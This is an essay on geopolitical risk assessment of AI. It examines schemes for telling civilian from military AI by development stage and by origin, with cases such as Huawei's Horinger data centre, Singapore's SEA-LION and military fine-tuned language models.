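# Classifying AI by Development Stage and Origin to Assess Geopolitical Risk

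## Telling civilian AI from military AI: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Governments that worry about a rival's AI therefore try to classify it. Some schemes classify AI by development stage, the point at which an outsider observes the technology, from chips and data through to systems in the field. Others classify it by origin, meaning where a model comes from. Both are meant to establish whether the technology serves civilian or military purposes, which is unusually hard to do for AI.

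The Chinese company Huawei has built a large data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for the research group Epoch AI using commercial satellite images. They measured the cooling units to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated that the computers in the four buildings with dense cooling could draw 286 megawatts. They concluded that three of the four were already running, based on evidence including vapour over one cooling tower and the coloured ghost images that spinning fans leave in satellite pictures. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they put the working hardware at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre,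 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

All of this concerns size. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, so Cottier and Bye could also say a little about the campus's purpose. They write that it likely serves a diverse set of users. The plume of vapour would look the same whether a bank or an air force rented the racks, and an analyst in Beijing would have the same trouble identifying users from pictures of Colossus 2.

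Corporate ties can also help distinguish civilian AI from military AI. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) covers 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them, about one in ten, have documented ties to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. Strider sells strategic intelligence and SCSP is a think tank that aims to strengthen America's position in AI, so their presentation is likely to be somewhat alarmist. They also state that large new data centres already serve military applications. But a supplier's ties to the army do not show what a particular data centre is used for, and ties to a sanctioned company may not involve the army at all.

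### What the data centre produces

Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart largely because developers can adapt a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to many tasks. They make a foundation model in two steps. In pre-training, they train the model to perform an exercise, such as predicting the next word in a sentence, on a vast quantity of data, much of it from the internet. Each round adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they encode general patterns in the data. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset to make it more useful in general or better at a particular task.

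*The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey (2024) wrote at OpenAI, gives an example of how little separates civilian from military use. After pre-training, a model may recognise objects in general. If it is then fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data, it may be able to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. A company that wanted to count lorries at ports could start from the same pre-trained model, so pre-training, the expensive part of the work, would be identical.

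Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. Training and inference are different workloads, or jobs that a chip runs, and they strain the hardware differently. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that training takes enormous amounts of computation to calculate how the parameters should change, while inference is often limited by how fast chips can move the model through memory. Hickey suggests that the power, water and heat involved in training the most advanced models might let satellites and sensors detect it. An observer who detected training this way would still have to guess whether the model was for civilian or military use, such as a shopping assistant or a targeting aid.

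The parameters, also called weights, fit into fairly small files, so a finished model is easy to copy or steal. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. A prominent example is Alibaba's Qwen family, which is offered to developers worldwide, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. Armed forces can also use open-weight models, which lets them skip pre-training and go straight to the cheap step of adapting the model.

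### The security dilemma

Long before AI data centres existed, political scientists had a theory of why misjudging a rival's purposes is dangerous. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements between them. Each state has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. This problem, called the security dilemma, can arise even when no state intends aggression. Britain, for example, depended on imports and wanted a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended.

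Jervis found that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is whether offsetting a dollar of spending on attacking forces takes more or less than a dollar of spending on defence. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to wait.

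The other variable is whether an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Fortifications are the clearest example of defence, since a fort cannot occupy another state's territory. When the difference is visible, states that are content with the status quo can recognise one another. They also get a warning, because an aggressor has to build recognisable attack weapons before using them. Those weapons are also the obvious ones for a treaty to ban.

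Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states may all be able to feel secure at once |
| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get a warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy attack weapons, and aggressors give themselves away |

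Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage and saw little difference between armies built to attack and armies built to defend, so they raced to arm and then, once war seemed likely, raced to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, the same decade would have been doubly stable. What people believe about a technology can therefore matter as much as what it does, and beliefs about AI vary a good deal.

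Jervis thought that in most of history, defence has had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces have looked alike. A state in that position has to judge its neighbours by how much they arm, since it can learn little from the kinds of weapon they have. He had to imagine a nuclear case to describe a world in which attack has the advantage and is also easy to recognise. In that case, both sides keep their missiles on submarines, and methods of hunting submarines work very well. A state could show restraint by not building the hunting equipment, though it would be strongly tempted to build it.

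Not everyone accepted that weapons divide in this way. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive. Jervis conceded that no simple definition works and that many cases are undecidable. But he agreed with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who had argued between the wars that an unclear boundary still leaves plenty of cases clearly on one side or the other.

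### Why the civilian question comes first

Jervis also noticed that states look at whether a rival's project has commercial value. New transport links cause more alarm if they have no commercial use, because then only a military reason is left. States can rarely make that inference about nuclear technology, or later about AI, because a commercial reason is nearly always available.

In 2019 the political scientist Tristan Volpe revised the theory to address this problem, using 3D printing in nuclear programmes as his case. Plants that enrich uranium can supply reactors or bombs, and printers that make reactor parts might one day make weapon parts. Neighbouring countries want to know whether a programme is meant to produce electricity or a bomb, and classifying its machines as offensive or defensive does little to help them. Volpe called the ease of telling the two purposes apart "dual-use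 distinguishability".

In Volpe's argument, a new technology affects the dilemma only if it makes weapons easier to produce. If it does, the outcome depends on how well outsiders can judge a country's motives. If they cannot judge them at all, every investment looks like a bomb programme, and rivals race or strike early. If motives are clear, countries that want only energy can expand without frightening anyone. Between these extremes, honest programmes struggle to prove their honesty while dishonest ones hide among them, and both face milder versions of the dilemma. Volpe also allowed that some technology could improve matters. Industrial 3D printers work from digital files and can carry sensors, so their records might help a peaceful programme show that it is peaceful.

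Hickey applies this reasoning to AI, with computing power as his main example. A hall full of chips cannot sensibly be called offensive or defensive, and neither can a dataset, because neither threatens anyone until someone builds a system with it and deploys that system. Hickey concludes that an observer has to establish whether a capability is military before asking whether it is for attack. He adds that the civilian-military distinction applies at every stage of development, while the offensive-defensive distinction applies only at some.

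The order is reasonable, but the answers settle less than one might hope. If the observer concludes that a model is military, Jervis's question of whether it is offensive or defensive is still open, since the model may guide interceptors or help to plan a strike. Concluding that a model is civilian is less reassuring than "defensive" was for Jervis, because a fort stays where it is, while a civilian model can be adapted for military use with some fine-tuning. Even a model that is never adapted may add to a country's wealth, which Hickey notes feeds military capacity. He also claims that civilian and military capabilities are easier to tell apart than offensive and defensive ones, which is hard to reconcile with his view that foundation models blur the line between civilian and military.

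### Distinguishability, integration and stage

Hickey uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily an outside observer can tell civilian from military use of a technology. A battleship is highly distinguishable because its size, shape and construction set it apart from a freighter. Hickey takes the concept from a 2023 article by Jane Vaynman and Volpe, who paired it with integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Drones are highly integrated because armies fly them on many kinds of missions and whole industries use them.

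Each property creates a different problem for monitoring a rival. If civilian and military versions look alike, inspectors must look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is used widely, a close inspection of one site may expose secrets about much else. Vaynman and Volpe, who tested both properties on a dataset of modern weapon technologies, expected arms control to have the worst prospects when both problems are present. Hickey puts foundation models roughly in this category, with high integration and fairly low distinguishability.

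"Fairly low" is an average, though, and Hickey's own addition to the theory is that distinguishability changes as a technology develops. States may cooperate in tracking uranium while competing over the deployment of warheads, so it matters where one looks. For AI he names four stages and rates each:

- inputs, meaning data, algorithms and computing power
- model capabilities, or what the trained model can do
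- system use cases, where people combine the model with software and hardware for particular tasks
- deployment, which covers who runs the system, under what rules and with which partners

The satellite images of Horinger show inputs. The stages can overlap, since developers often keep fine-tuning a model after deploying it, so a judgement about its capabilities can go out of date without any visible sign.

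### Three senses of origin

A government may also want to know an AI model's origin, which can mean three things. The first is the developer's country, where the organisation that made the model is based. The second is whether the model comes from a commercial or a state programme, which depends on who funds and directs the work. The third is its lineage, the earlier model or models from which its developers derived it.

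Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, shows how much a model's developer and its lineage can differ in origin. Its developer, AI Singapore, is a national programme launched by the country's National Research Foundation. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a government minister, called SEA-LION one of two national models in a S$70 million state programme. The latest version, however, has a Chinese commercial lineage. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that AI Singapore built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with technical support from Alibaba Cloud. Qwen3-32B had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the added Southeast Asian material came to 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of that amount.

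Lineage can also change when nothing else does. SEA-LION previously used models from the American company Meta, and the *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, lists Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama alongside Qwen as foundations for the family. A foreign ministry that wanted to keep out "Chinese AI" would admit the latest SEA-LION if it classified models by the developer's country, but refuse it if it classified them by lineage.

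Developers also do not always disclose a model's lineage. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, confirmed that its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor had left this out of the launch and confirmed it only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. One of its vice-presidents said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final product. By that measure, Composer 2 is mostly Cursor's own work, whereas the latest SEA-LION is almost entirely Qwen when measured by training data. The two measures are not comparable, so a rule based on lineage would have to choose one and set a limit on the base model's share.

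## Theory: rating AI by stage of development

Hickey divides his four stages of AI development into eleven components and rates the distinguishability of each. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists him as a research scientist on OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, so he was rating his employer's products, among other things.

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
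| | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Model capabilities | Generality | Falls as models become more general |
| | Domain knowledge | Falls as models become more expert in key fields |
| | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as capabilities become harder to gauge |
| System use cases | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
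| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military deployments become more specialised |
| | Capability spillover | Falls as civilian capabilities spill over into military ones |

He attaches policy proposals to the components, such as sharing test results and limiting weapons platforms. The table gives a level for six components but only a direction of change for the other five, so it doesn't show whether a model's capabilities reveal more than its software does.

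### Inputs

Data gets a low rating because most of it is general. Hickey thinks an inspector would learn little about a developer from the pre-training dataset, and more from the smaller dataset that the developer chose for fine-tuning. But the developer can fine-tune the model again later, with data that no inspector has seen.

Algorithms rate worst. Researchers know the broad principles, but developers of the most advanced models keep the details secret. Hickey also counts a model's weights, which are easily stolen, as algorithms. This is odd, because training produces the weights, and they hold the capabilities that he rates at the next stage.

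Computing power works a little better, mainly because it is physical. Nuclear inspectors can follow uranium, which leaves a detectable trail. Hickey suggests following extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, because when he wrote, only the Dutch company ASML made them and it had few customers. That would help an observer find the chips, but the observer would then have to establish whether they were running foundation models, whether the workload was training or inference, and whether the purpose was civilian or military.

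The type of chip can suggest what an AI system is for. Hickey expects armed forces to use older types of chip in field equipment, which needs to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast. Chip type doesn't help identify military surveillance analysis or weapons research, which can run on ordinary commercial chips in an ordinary data centre.

Hickey describes inputs as generally the least distinguishable stage but also the least threatening. Chips and data give a state only the potential to build a weapon. The state still has to train a model, adapt it, connect it to military equipment, test it and teach people to use it. An observer who misjudges a data centre should therefore have time to correct the mistake as better evidence appears, which would make uncertainty less harmful at this stage than at later ones.

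This is reassuring only if the later steps are slow or easy to see, and fine-tuning may be neither. Governments also do not always wait for the better evidence. The United States restricts exports to China of chips in the 16-nanometre class and below, whatever their intended use. Hickey calls this kind of control a coarse tool because it often holds back both civilian and military work. A country that loses access to chips may see the loss itself as a threat, even if it never meant to use them for military purposes.

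### Capabilities

Hickey expects models' abilities to reveal less about their purpose as the models improve. A system that drives cars has little knowledge of anything else, which limits both its uses and the harm it can do. Military strategy requires strategic awareness, long-term planning and knowledge of military affairs, but companies also want models with the first two.

Hickey thinks that expertise in sensitive fields blurs the line further. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and in biology it can be hard to separate necessary research from dangerous work. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) complain in *Mind the Gap* that the debate on dual-use AI has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting. Hickey's discussion of domain knowledge has the same emphasis,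 although he mentions surveillance elsewhere. Biological weapons are a poor test case for his purposes because knowledge of how to make them is dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas identifying vehicles in aerial images is routine work for both companies and armies.

Even on military questions, a general-purpose model can outscore one trained specifically on military material. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it further on public American military doctrine, government documents and defence news. They then tested it on questions about similar material, having kept the source passages out of the training data. It scored 86 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, up from 72 per cent for the original model, but GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 92 per cent.

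Anyone who used high scores to identify military models would therefore pick GPT-5 first. GPT-5 may have had some advantage, because Park and colleagues also used it to filter the questions, and the test covers published knowledge rather than secret procedures. Still, the result fits Hickey's view that general models learn enough about many fields that expertise in one is a weak sign of what a model was built for.

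He is also pessimistic because nobody can measure a model as they would measure a missile, which has a location and a range. Developers can predict that larger models will be better in general, but not how much they will improve in a particular field. They have to test a model to find out what it can do, and while companies often test civilian models in the open, armed forces usually test theirs in secret. This uncertainty matters, but it is partly a separate problem, because a government could know exactly what a rival's model can do without knowing whether an army is using it.

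### Systems and deployment

Hardware gets the only high rating because military equipment does specialised jobs, and observers can watch how a state tests and positions it. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that uses older, narrower machine learning. It can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported a 2009 American plan to deploy it because it would have been little use against Russian missiles. The United States could therefore use the deployment to show that it was worried about Iran. A foundation model might learn to track longer-range missiles too, but the interceptors would still need physical changes to hit them.

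But the high rating applies to the equipment, not to the AI inside it. An observer who recognises a missile launcher can tell that it is military without knowing which model it runs, or whether it runs one. Hickey acknowledges this problem when he writes about inspections. He says operators can change software so easily that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using.

Software is harder to classify than hardware because users can repurpose it without rebuilding it. The same chatbot technology can serve customers or conduct psychological operations, and a company's logistics tool could manage an army's supplies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least monitor users and cut them off. It loses that control if it releases the weights, and users can then also undo the safety training. Hacking is particularly hard to interpret, since the victim may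 not know who broke in, and an intruder who entered a network for defensive reasons may later use that access to attack.

The information environment is the body of evidence on which observers rely, not a part of the AI system itself. Hickey thinks foundation models both degrade and improve it. They make convincing fakes cheaper to produce and give adversaries a reason to tamper with the data from which other models learn. They also help analysts get through more satellite images and sensor readings, and by combining several kinds of evidence they force a deceiver to falsify all of them. He says more research is needed to establish which effect is larger, so his "medium" is closer to "unknown" than to a finding of moderate visibility.

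At the deployment stage, much depends on whether armed forces and civilians use different models. Drones need to navigate and cannot always wait for a distant data centre, so they tend to carry small models on board. Office assistants need general analytical skill and mostly run in the cloud. Hickey is less confident that military and civilian models will differ in this way for military planning, and he expects them to be similar for scientific and engineering research.

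Companies do not seem to be building many models that are specialised from the start. The AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense* quotes the institute's Heidy Khlaaf as saying that some companies were offering models pre-trained on commercial data to the military, rather than models trained purely on military data.

Fine-tuning can add specialisation later, but outsiders may see little evidence of it. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The fine-tuned model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, significantly worse in two, and tied in seven. Some of the ties are weak evidence that the models perform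 equally well. On the cyber questions at medium effort, for example, the fine-tuned model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but with only 142 questions the difference was not statistically significant. The developer, EdgeRunner AI, also keeps its military questions secret, so outsiders cannot readily repeat the tests.

The comparison with the original OpenAI model matters more for distinguishability. On six public tests of general ability, again at three levels of effort, FitzGerald and colleagues found only one significant decline in eighteen comparisons, so the military version had kept nearly all of the original's civilian skills. A tester who asked both models ordinary science and arithmetic questions would have had little chance of telling which was the military version.

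### How firm the ratings are

Hickey explains his ratings but gives no procedure for reaching them. He does not say what evidence would move data from "low" to "medium", or what makes algorithms "very low" rather than "low". The political scientists who developed the concept of distinguishability published a codebook with their dataset and scored each technology only as low or high. They considered its physical features, how similar the military and civilian routes to developing it were, how states deployed it, and how fast they could convert it. Hickey uses finer grades with less support. Another analyst could fill in the table differently from the same evidence without making an identifiable mistake.

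He also never specifies who is observing. The rating for data depends on what an inspector could learn from a training dataset, while the rating for computing power depends largely on tracking and satellite images. The rating for software relies on what companies can learn about their own customers. OpenAI may know a lot about who is using ChatGPT, while a foreign government knows very little, so a single "medium" rating leaves out most of what that government would want to know. Naming the observer for each row would help, and so would having several people score the table independently.

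Hickey acknowledges that there was not yet enough information for a full typology of military uses, and that the distinguishability of such a new technology was still uncertain. His ratings are best treated as reasoned hypotheses, not as measurements that can be averaged or put into a formula.

### The conversion ratio

Hickey offers a formula for spillover, the conversion ratio, which divides the percentage rise in military capability by the percentage rise in civilian capability that caused it. Suppose better models raise a country's civilian capability by 20 per cent. If its military capability rises by 4 per cent as a result, the ratio is 0.2, and the military has gained little from civilian progress. If it rises by 18 per cent, the ratio is 0.9. Hickey treats a ratio close to 1 as a sign of low distinguishability, because civilian and military progress are then closely tied.

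In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low. Models were not reliable enough for many military settings, and armed forces would have to test them at length and retrain their staff. Most AI companies also earned their revenue from civilian customers. By contrast, Fairchild Semiconductor, an early American chip company, once received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA. Hickey argues that products from such companies were more likely to suit military needs, which made the ratio higher.

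The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know what to put into it. Hickey gives no unit for military capability and no period over which to measure the gains, although an army may take years to adopt something that companies use within weeks. Even test scores, which at least are numbers, give unstable answers. Park and colleagues did not calculate the ratio, but they published general and military scores for several models, and these can stand in for x and y:

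| Change of model | Military test | General gain (x) | Military gain (y) | Ratio (y/x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-30B | Multiple choice | 8.8% | 1.1% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-30B | Open-ended | 8.8% | 13.8% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-30B to GPT-5 | Multiple choice | 19.2% | 18.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B to GPT-5 | Open-ended | 19.2% | 15.1% | 0.78 |

Moving from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one gives a ratio of 0.12 or 1.57, depending only on whether the military questions were multiple-choice or open-ended. On Hickey's interpretation, the multiple-choice result would suggest that civilian and military AI are fairly separate, and the open-ended result that they are thoroughly entangled. The ratios also depend on the scale, and become 0.24 and 1.11 if one measures how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrank instead of how much the score rose. These tests cover only knowledge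 of doctrine and defence news, and a percentage gain in the ability to fight would be much harder to measure.

Hickey's definition covers deliberate as well as accidental conversion, but his ratio makes sense only for military gains that follow from civilian progress. When Park and colleagues turned the Qwen base model into their defence model, its average general score rose by about 1 per cent and its multiple-choice military score by about 19 per cent. The ratio is nearly 17 because the developers were aiming for military knowledge and the formula divides by a civilian gain close to zero.

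The ratio also does not show what it is supposed to indicate, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Hickey notes that electricity made naval ships faster, improved their communications and helped them to evade detection. Electricity also had enormous civilian uses, but its adoption by navies did not make a battleship harder to tell from a freighter. Conversely, if an army and a bank use the same chatbot to summarise meetings, the army may gain almost no fighting power, but an observer will still find the two deployments hard to tell apart. A high ratio gives rivals a reason to worry about a country's civilian progress, so it belongs in an estimate of threat.

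### The user decides

Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military "depends on who the user is". This is sensible, but it counts against rating the model alone. A model that answers questions about engine repair is civilian at a haulage company and military at an air base, even though its weights are the same in both places. Testing the model can show what someone could do with it, but an observer needs contracts, records of use or a view of the system in operation to find out how it is being used.

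The ratings can be read more generously as estimates of how much each stage reveals about the user. A missile launcher reveals a lot because hardly anyone except an army has a use for one, whereas many kinds of organisation want chips. Generality lowers the rating because it widens the range of possible users. On this reading, the table is a guide to where an observer should look for evidence, which is a more convincing use for it than grading AI.

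Even the user's identity may not be enough to assess risk. An army can use a model to process requests for leave, and a private contractor can use one to select targets. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and left the company in 2025, describes a harder case in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-weight models, and a company spokesperson said this use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. The AI's reported role was to turn spoken commands into digital ones.

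Everyone knew that the user was military, but they disagreed over whether turning speech into commands counts as helping to build a weapon. Shoker says the answer depends on whether a model can be judged in isolation from the weapon system around it. She is sceptical that it can, writing that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger", and compares the case to Google's claim in 2018 that its object-detection software for the Pentagon's Project Maven was "non-offensive".

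Her account also weakens Hickey's hope that company policies will make deployments easier to interpret. When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. It dropped the prohibition in 2024, and she found that the new wording gave few specifics. She thinks AI companies keep such policies vague so that their leaders can change course. If a former insider cannot say with confidence what a policy allows, a foreign government is unlikely to be much reassured by it.

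### What has dated since 2024

Hickey wrote that all the companies producing frontier (the most advanced) models were American, which he saw as something of a guardrail because they could refuse certain military uses. But Chinese companies have since published models good enough for others to build on, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi. Park and colleagues' defence model, a South Korean project funded mostly by the defence company Hanwha Systems, also started from a Chinese model. OpenAI has released open-weight models too, including the one that EdgeRunner AI adapted. An army that an American company turns away now has alternatives, even if the best models are still American.

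His description of military use as very limited is also out of date. By February 2026, according to Shoker, the Pentagon was asking AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI agreed to that wording, while Anthropic resisted it. The conversion ratio may still be low, because armed forces can use a technology widely before they gain much from it, but a judgement from 2024 is not enough to establish that.

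Hickey also noted that few people were testing foundation models for military abilities, and urged researchers to develop such tests. Several groups, including Park and colleagues and FitzGerald and colleagues, have now developed them. Their results so far suggest that the tests can measure military knowledge quite well, but will not necessarily identify which models are military.

### Other accounts of the danger

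Hickey puts the civilian question ahead of Jervis's question about attack and defence. He also notes that critics have found offence-defence theory vague, hard to apply and of doubtful value for prediction. He prefers to treat foundation models as an information problem, in which states cannot learn enough about one another's intentions.

The criticism applies almost word for word to Hickey's own ratings. He also depends on the older theory more than he admits. Aegis was obviously military, and by his account it reassured Moscow because it was defensive and could do little against Russian missiles. His best example of clear hardware therefore involves telling defence from attack, as Jervis proposed, rather than civilian from military.

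Hickey also responds to the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who sees the danger in dependence on digital technology. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, Schneider (2016) argues that this technology makes armed forces both more capable and more vulnerable, which she calls the capability-vulnerability paradox. One of her examples is the radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. An analogue radar needs skilled operators and can accept only a few targets from other sources, while a digital one receives targets over a network and can handle more of them. For one Soviet-designed missile system, the advertised chance of destroying a target rose from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99 after a digital upgrade. But an enemy can attack the network, the software or the hardware bought from suppliers, and operators who have always relied on automatic displays may not notice when someone is deceiving them.

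In a crisis, this gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side's best hope is to disable its opponent's networks before the fighting starts. The stronger side knows this and may attack early to protect its networks if it can no longer fight without them. Schneider compares this with Japan in 1941, which depended on oil for its navy and attacked Pearl Harbor partly because of an American oil embargo. In the later article that Hickey cites, Schneider attributes the instability to the combination of a state's dependence on the new capability and its adversaries' ability to exploit the weaknesses.

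Hickey accepts that access to energy and computing power will matter, but argues that the paradox is hard to apply beyond the input stage. This view seems too narrow. Schneider likens digital technology to roads and railways, an infrastructure that connects many weapons and every level of command. Much of the dependence therefore arises when armed forces deploy it. FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, run a military model on laptops partly because in wartime an enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the connection to it.

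Schneider's argument also raises the possibility that improving distinguishability could sometimes make states less safe, whereas Hickey assumes that they will be safer if they can tell which AI is military. If a government learned for certain that its rival's targeting depended on one particular data centre, it would also know what to hit first. Better information would calm rivals who feared a military programme that did not exist, but it might encourage them to attack if the programme was real and easy to disable.

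Amir Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, puts more weight on the people who interpret a technology. Hickey cites him to support asking the civilian question first, but Lupovici's argument goes further. It combines the spiral of the ordinary security dilemma, in which each side reacts to the other, with securitization, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Those who voice the threat choose how to explain why a dual-use technology is dangerous, and use that explanation to win support for measures against opponents who have the technology. The opponents respond, which makes everyone less secure and keeps the spiral going.

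If Lupovici is right, an ambiguous technology does not always provoke the same amount of fear. A British data centre would probably alarm American officials much less than a Chinese one of the same size, even if satellite pictures revealed equally little about both. The alliance between Britain and the United States explains much of that difference, so the comparison does not prove that rhetoric causes it. But it suggests that a rating for the technology cannot predict the reaction to it. Officials may even use the rating to argue for opposite policies. One who wants restrictions can cite low distinguishability as a reason to treat all of a rival's AI as military, while one who wants trade can cite the same rating to reply that nobody has shown it is military.

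## Theory: sorting AI by commercial or state origin

Reactions to AI depend partly on how officials describe it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) tries to account for this by classifying AI according to the institutions that build it and the kind of politics that surrounds it. Max describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed people across many domains. "Low-AGI" means commercial systems for the public, while "high-AGI" means systems that states build for defence, intelligence and their own survival. "Low" and "high" refer to types of politics, so a low-AGI system may well be more capable than a high-AGI one.

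Origin here means whether an AI comes from a commercial or state programme. Max's examples of low-AGI include foundation models that companies already offer to consumers, so it is fair to test his scheme on existing AI.

Max thinks the term "dual use" is misleading because it implies that a technology's main purpose is harmless and any harm is a side effect. A state that commissions AI to defeat an enemy has no such harmless purpose.

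### Six differences

Max compares the two types in six respects:

| | Low-AGI | High-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Character** | Commercial: a product or service | Sovereign: a lever of state power |
| **Nature** | A tool for raising productivity and making a profit | A strategic asset for military, intelligence and security aims |
| **Architecture** | Probabilistic and general, designed for scale; data is easy to obtain | Robust and secure, leaning towards deterministic, closed-loop systems; secure data is scarce |
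| **Ethos** | Market demand, shareholder value and a public code of ethics | Deterrence and pre-emption, with internal ethics tied to military necessity |
| **Governance** | Regulators and public opinion; cautious about reputation and liability | Secrecy and national command; more tolerant of risk in critical uses |
| **Tempo** | Quarterly earnings and product releases | Continuous development, with deployment when missions require it |

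Character and nature both amount to purpose, and ethos largely follows from it, so the table contains fewer than six independent tests.

Architecture would be the most useful row for an outside tester, since it is the only one about the software itself. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and Max imagines sensors, reasoning software and actions linked under fixed rules. But the military models from FitzGerald and colleagues and from Park and colleagues are commercial language models with extra training, and are as probabilistic as the originals. Max could answer that the fixed rules belong to the weapon or command system around the model. In that case, the rules are evidence of how someone uses a model, not of its origin.

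The table also assumes that an AI's purpose matches the kind of organisation that built it, so some cases don't fit clearly in one column. Singapore's SEA-LION models come from a state programme but have nothing to do with deterrence. EdgeRunner AI is a private company that makes models for soldiers.

### High and low politics

Scholars of international relations use "high politics" for matters of security and survival, and "low politics" for matters such as trade and technical cooperation. Realists think security dominates relations between states, so they treat high politics as what matters most. Liberals expect cooperation over trade to soften rivalry over security. Max follows Casier, who in *Not on speaking terms, but business as usual* (2020) treats "high" and "low" as labels that politicians apply. European governments, for example, mostly left gas to companies, but treated it as a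 security threat when Russia cut off supplies in 2006 and 2009. Later it became routine business again.

Casier wanted to explain relations between the EU and Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The two sides suspended their formal partnership, and the EU renewed its sanctions every six months. Yet Russia's share of the EU's imported gas rose from about a third before the crisis to 39.9 per cent in 2016, and nearly 11,000 students took part in exchanges from 2015 to 2017.

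Casier explains this with construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things further from their own experience. An engineer who solves a pipeline problem with a Russian colleague sees a particular person with a particular job. A head of government has to guess at Russia's intentions from a distance and tends to fall back on ideology. Casier therefore argues that goodwill among engineers rarely reaches their leaders, and that hostility among leaders rarely reaches the engineers unless a government imposes it, for example through sanctions.

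Max applies this to AI. Commercial developers deal directly with users and regulators, but hardly anyone has seen a rival's classified systems, so officials who imagine the worst have little evidence to correct them. Military programmes still acquire commercial techniques by hiring people, copying products and spying, but they don't acquire the trust between the people who developed those techniques. Max thinks this is why China's use of open research has not reassured the US government.

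The psychological theory has since done badly in a large test. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each varied one kind of distance and measured whether people thought of actions by their purpose, which is more abstract, or by the practical steps involved. Distance in time shifted the answers by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space shifted them by 0.04, compared with 0.55, and making an event less likely had almost no effect. Social distance, probably the closest of the four to how officials see a foreign rival, made answers less abstract, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences in how positive the more and less abstract answers sounded.

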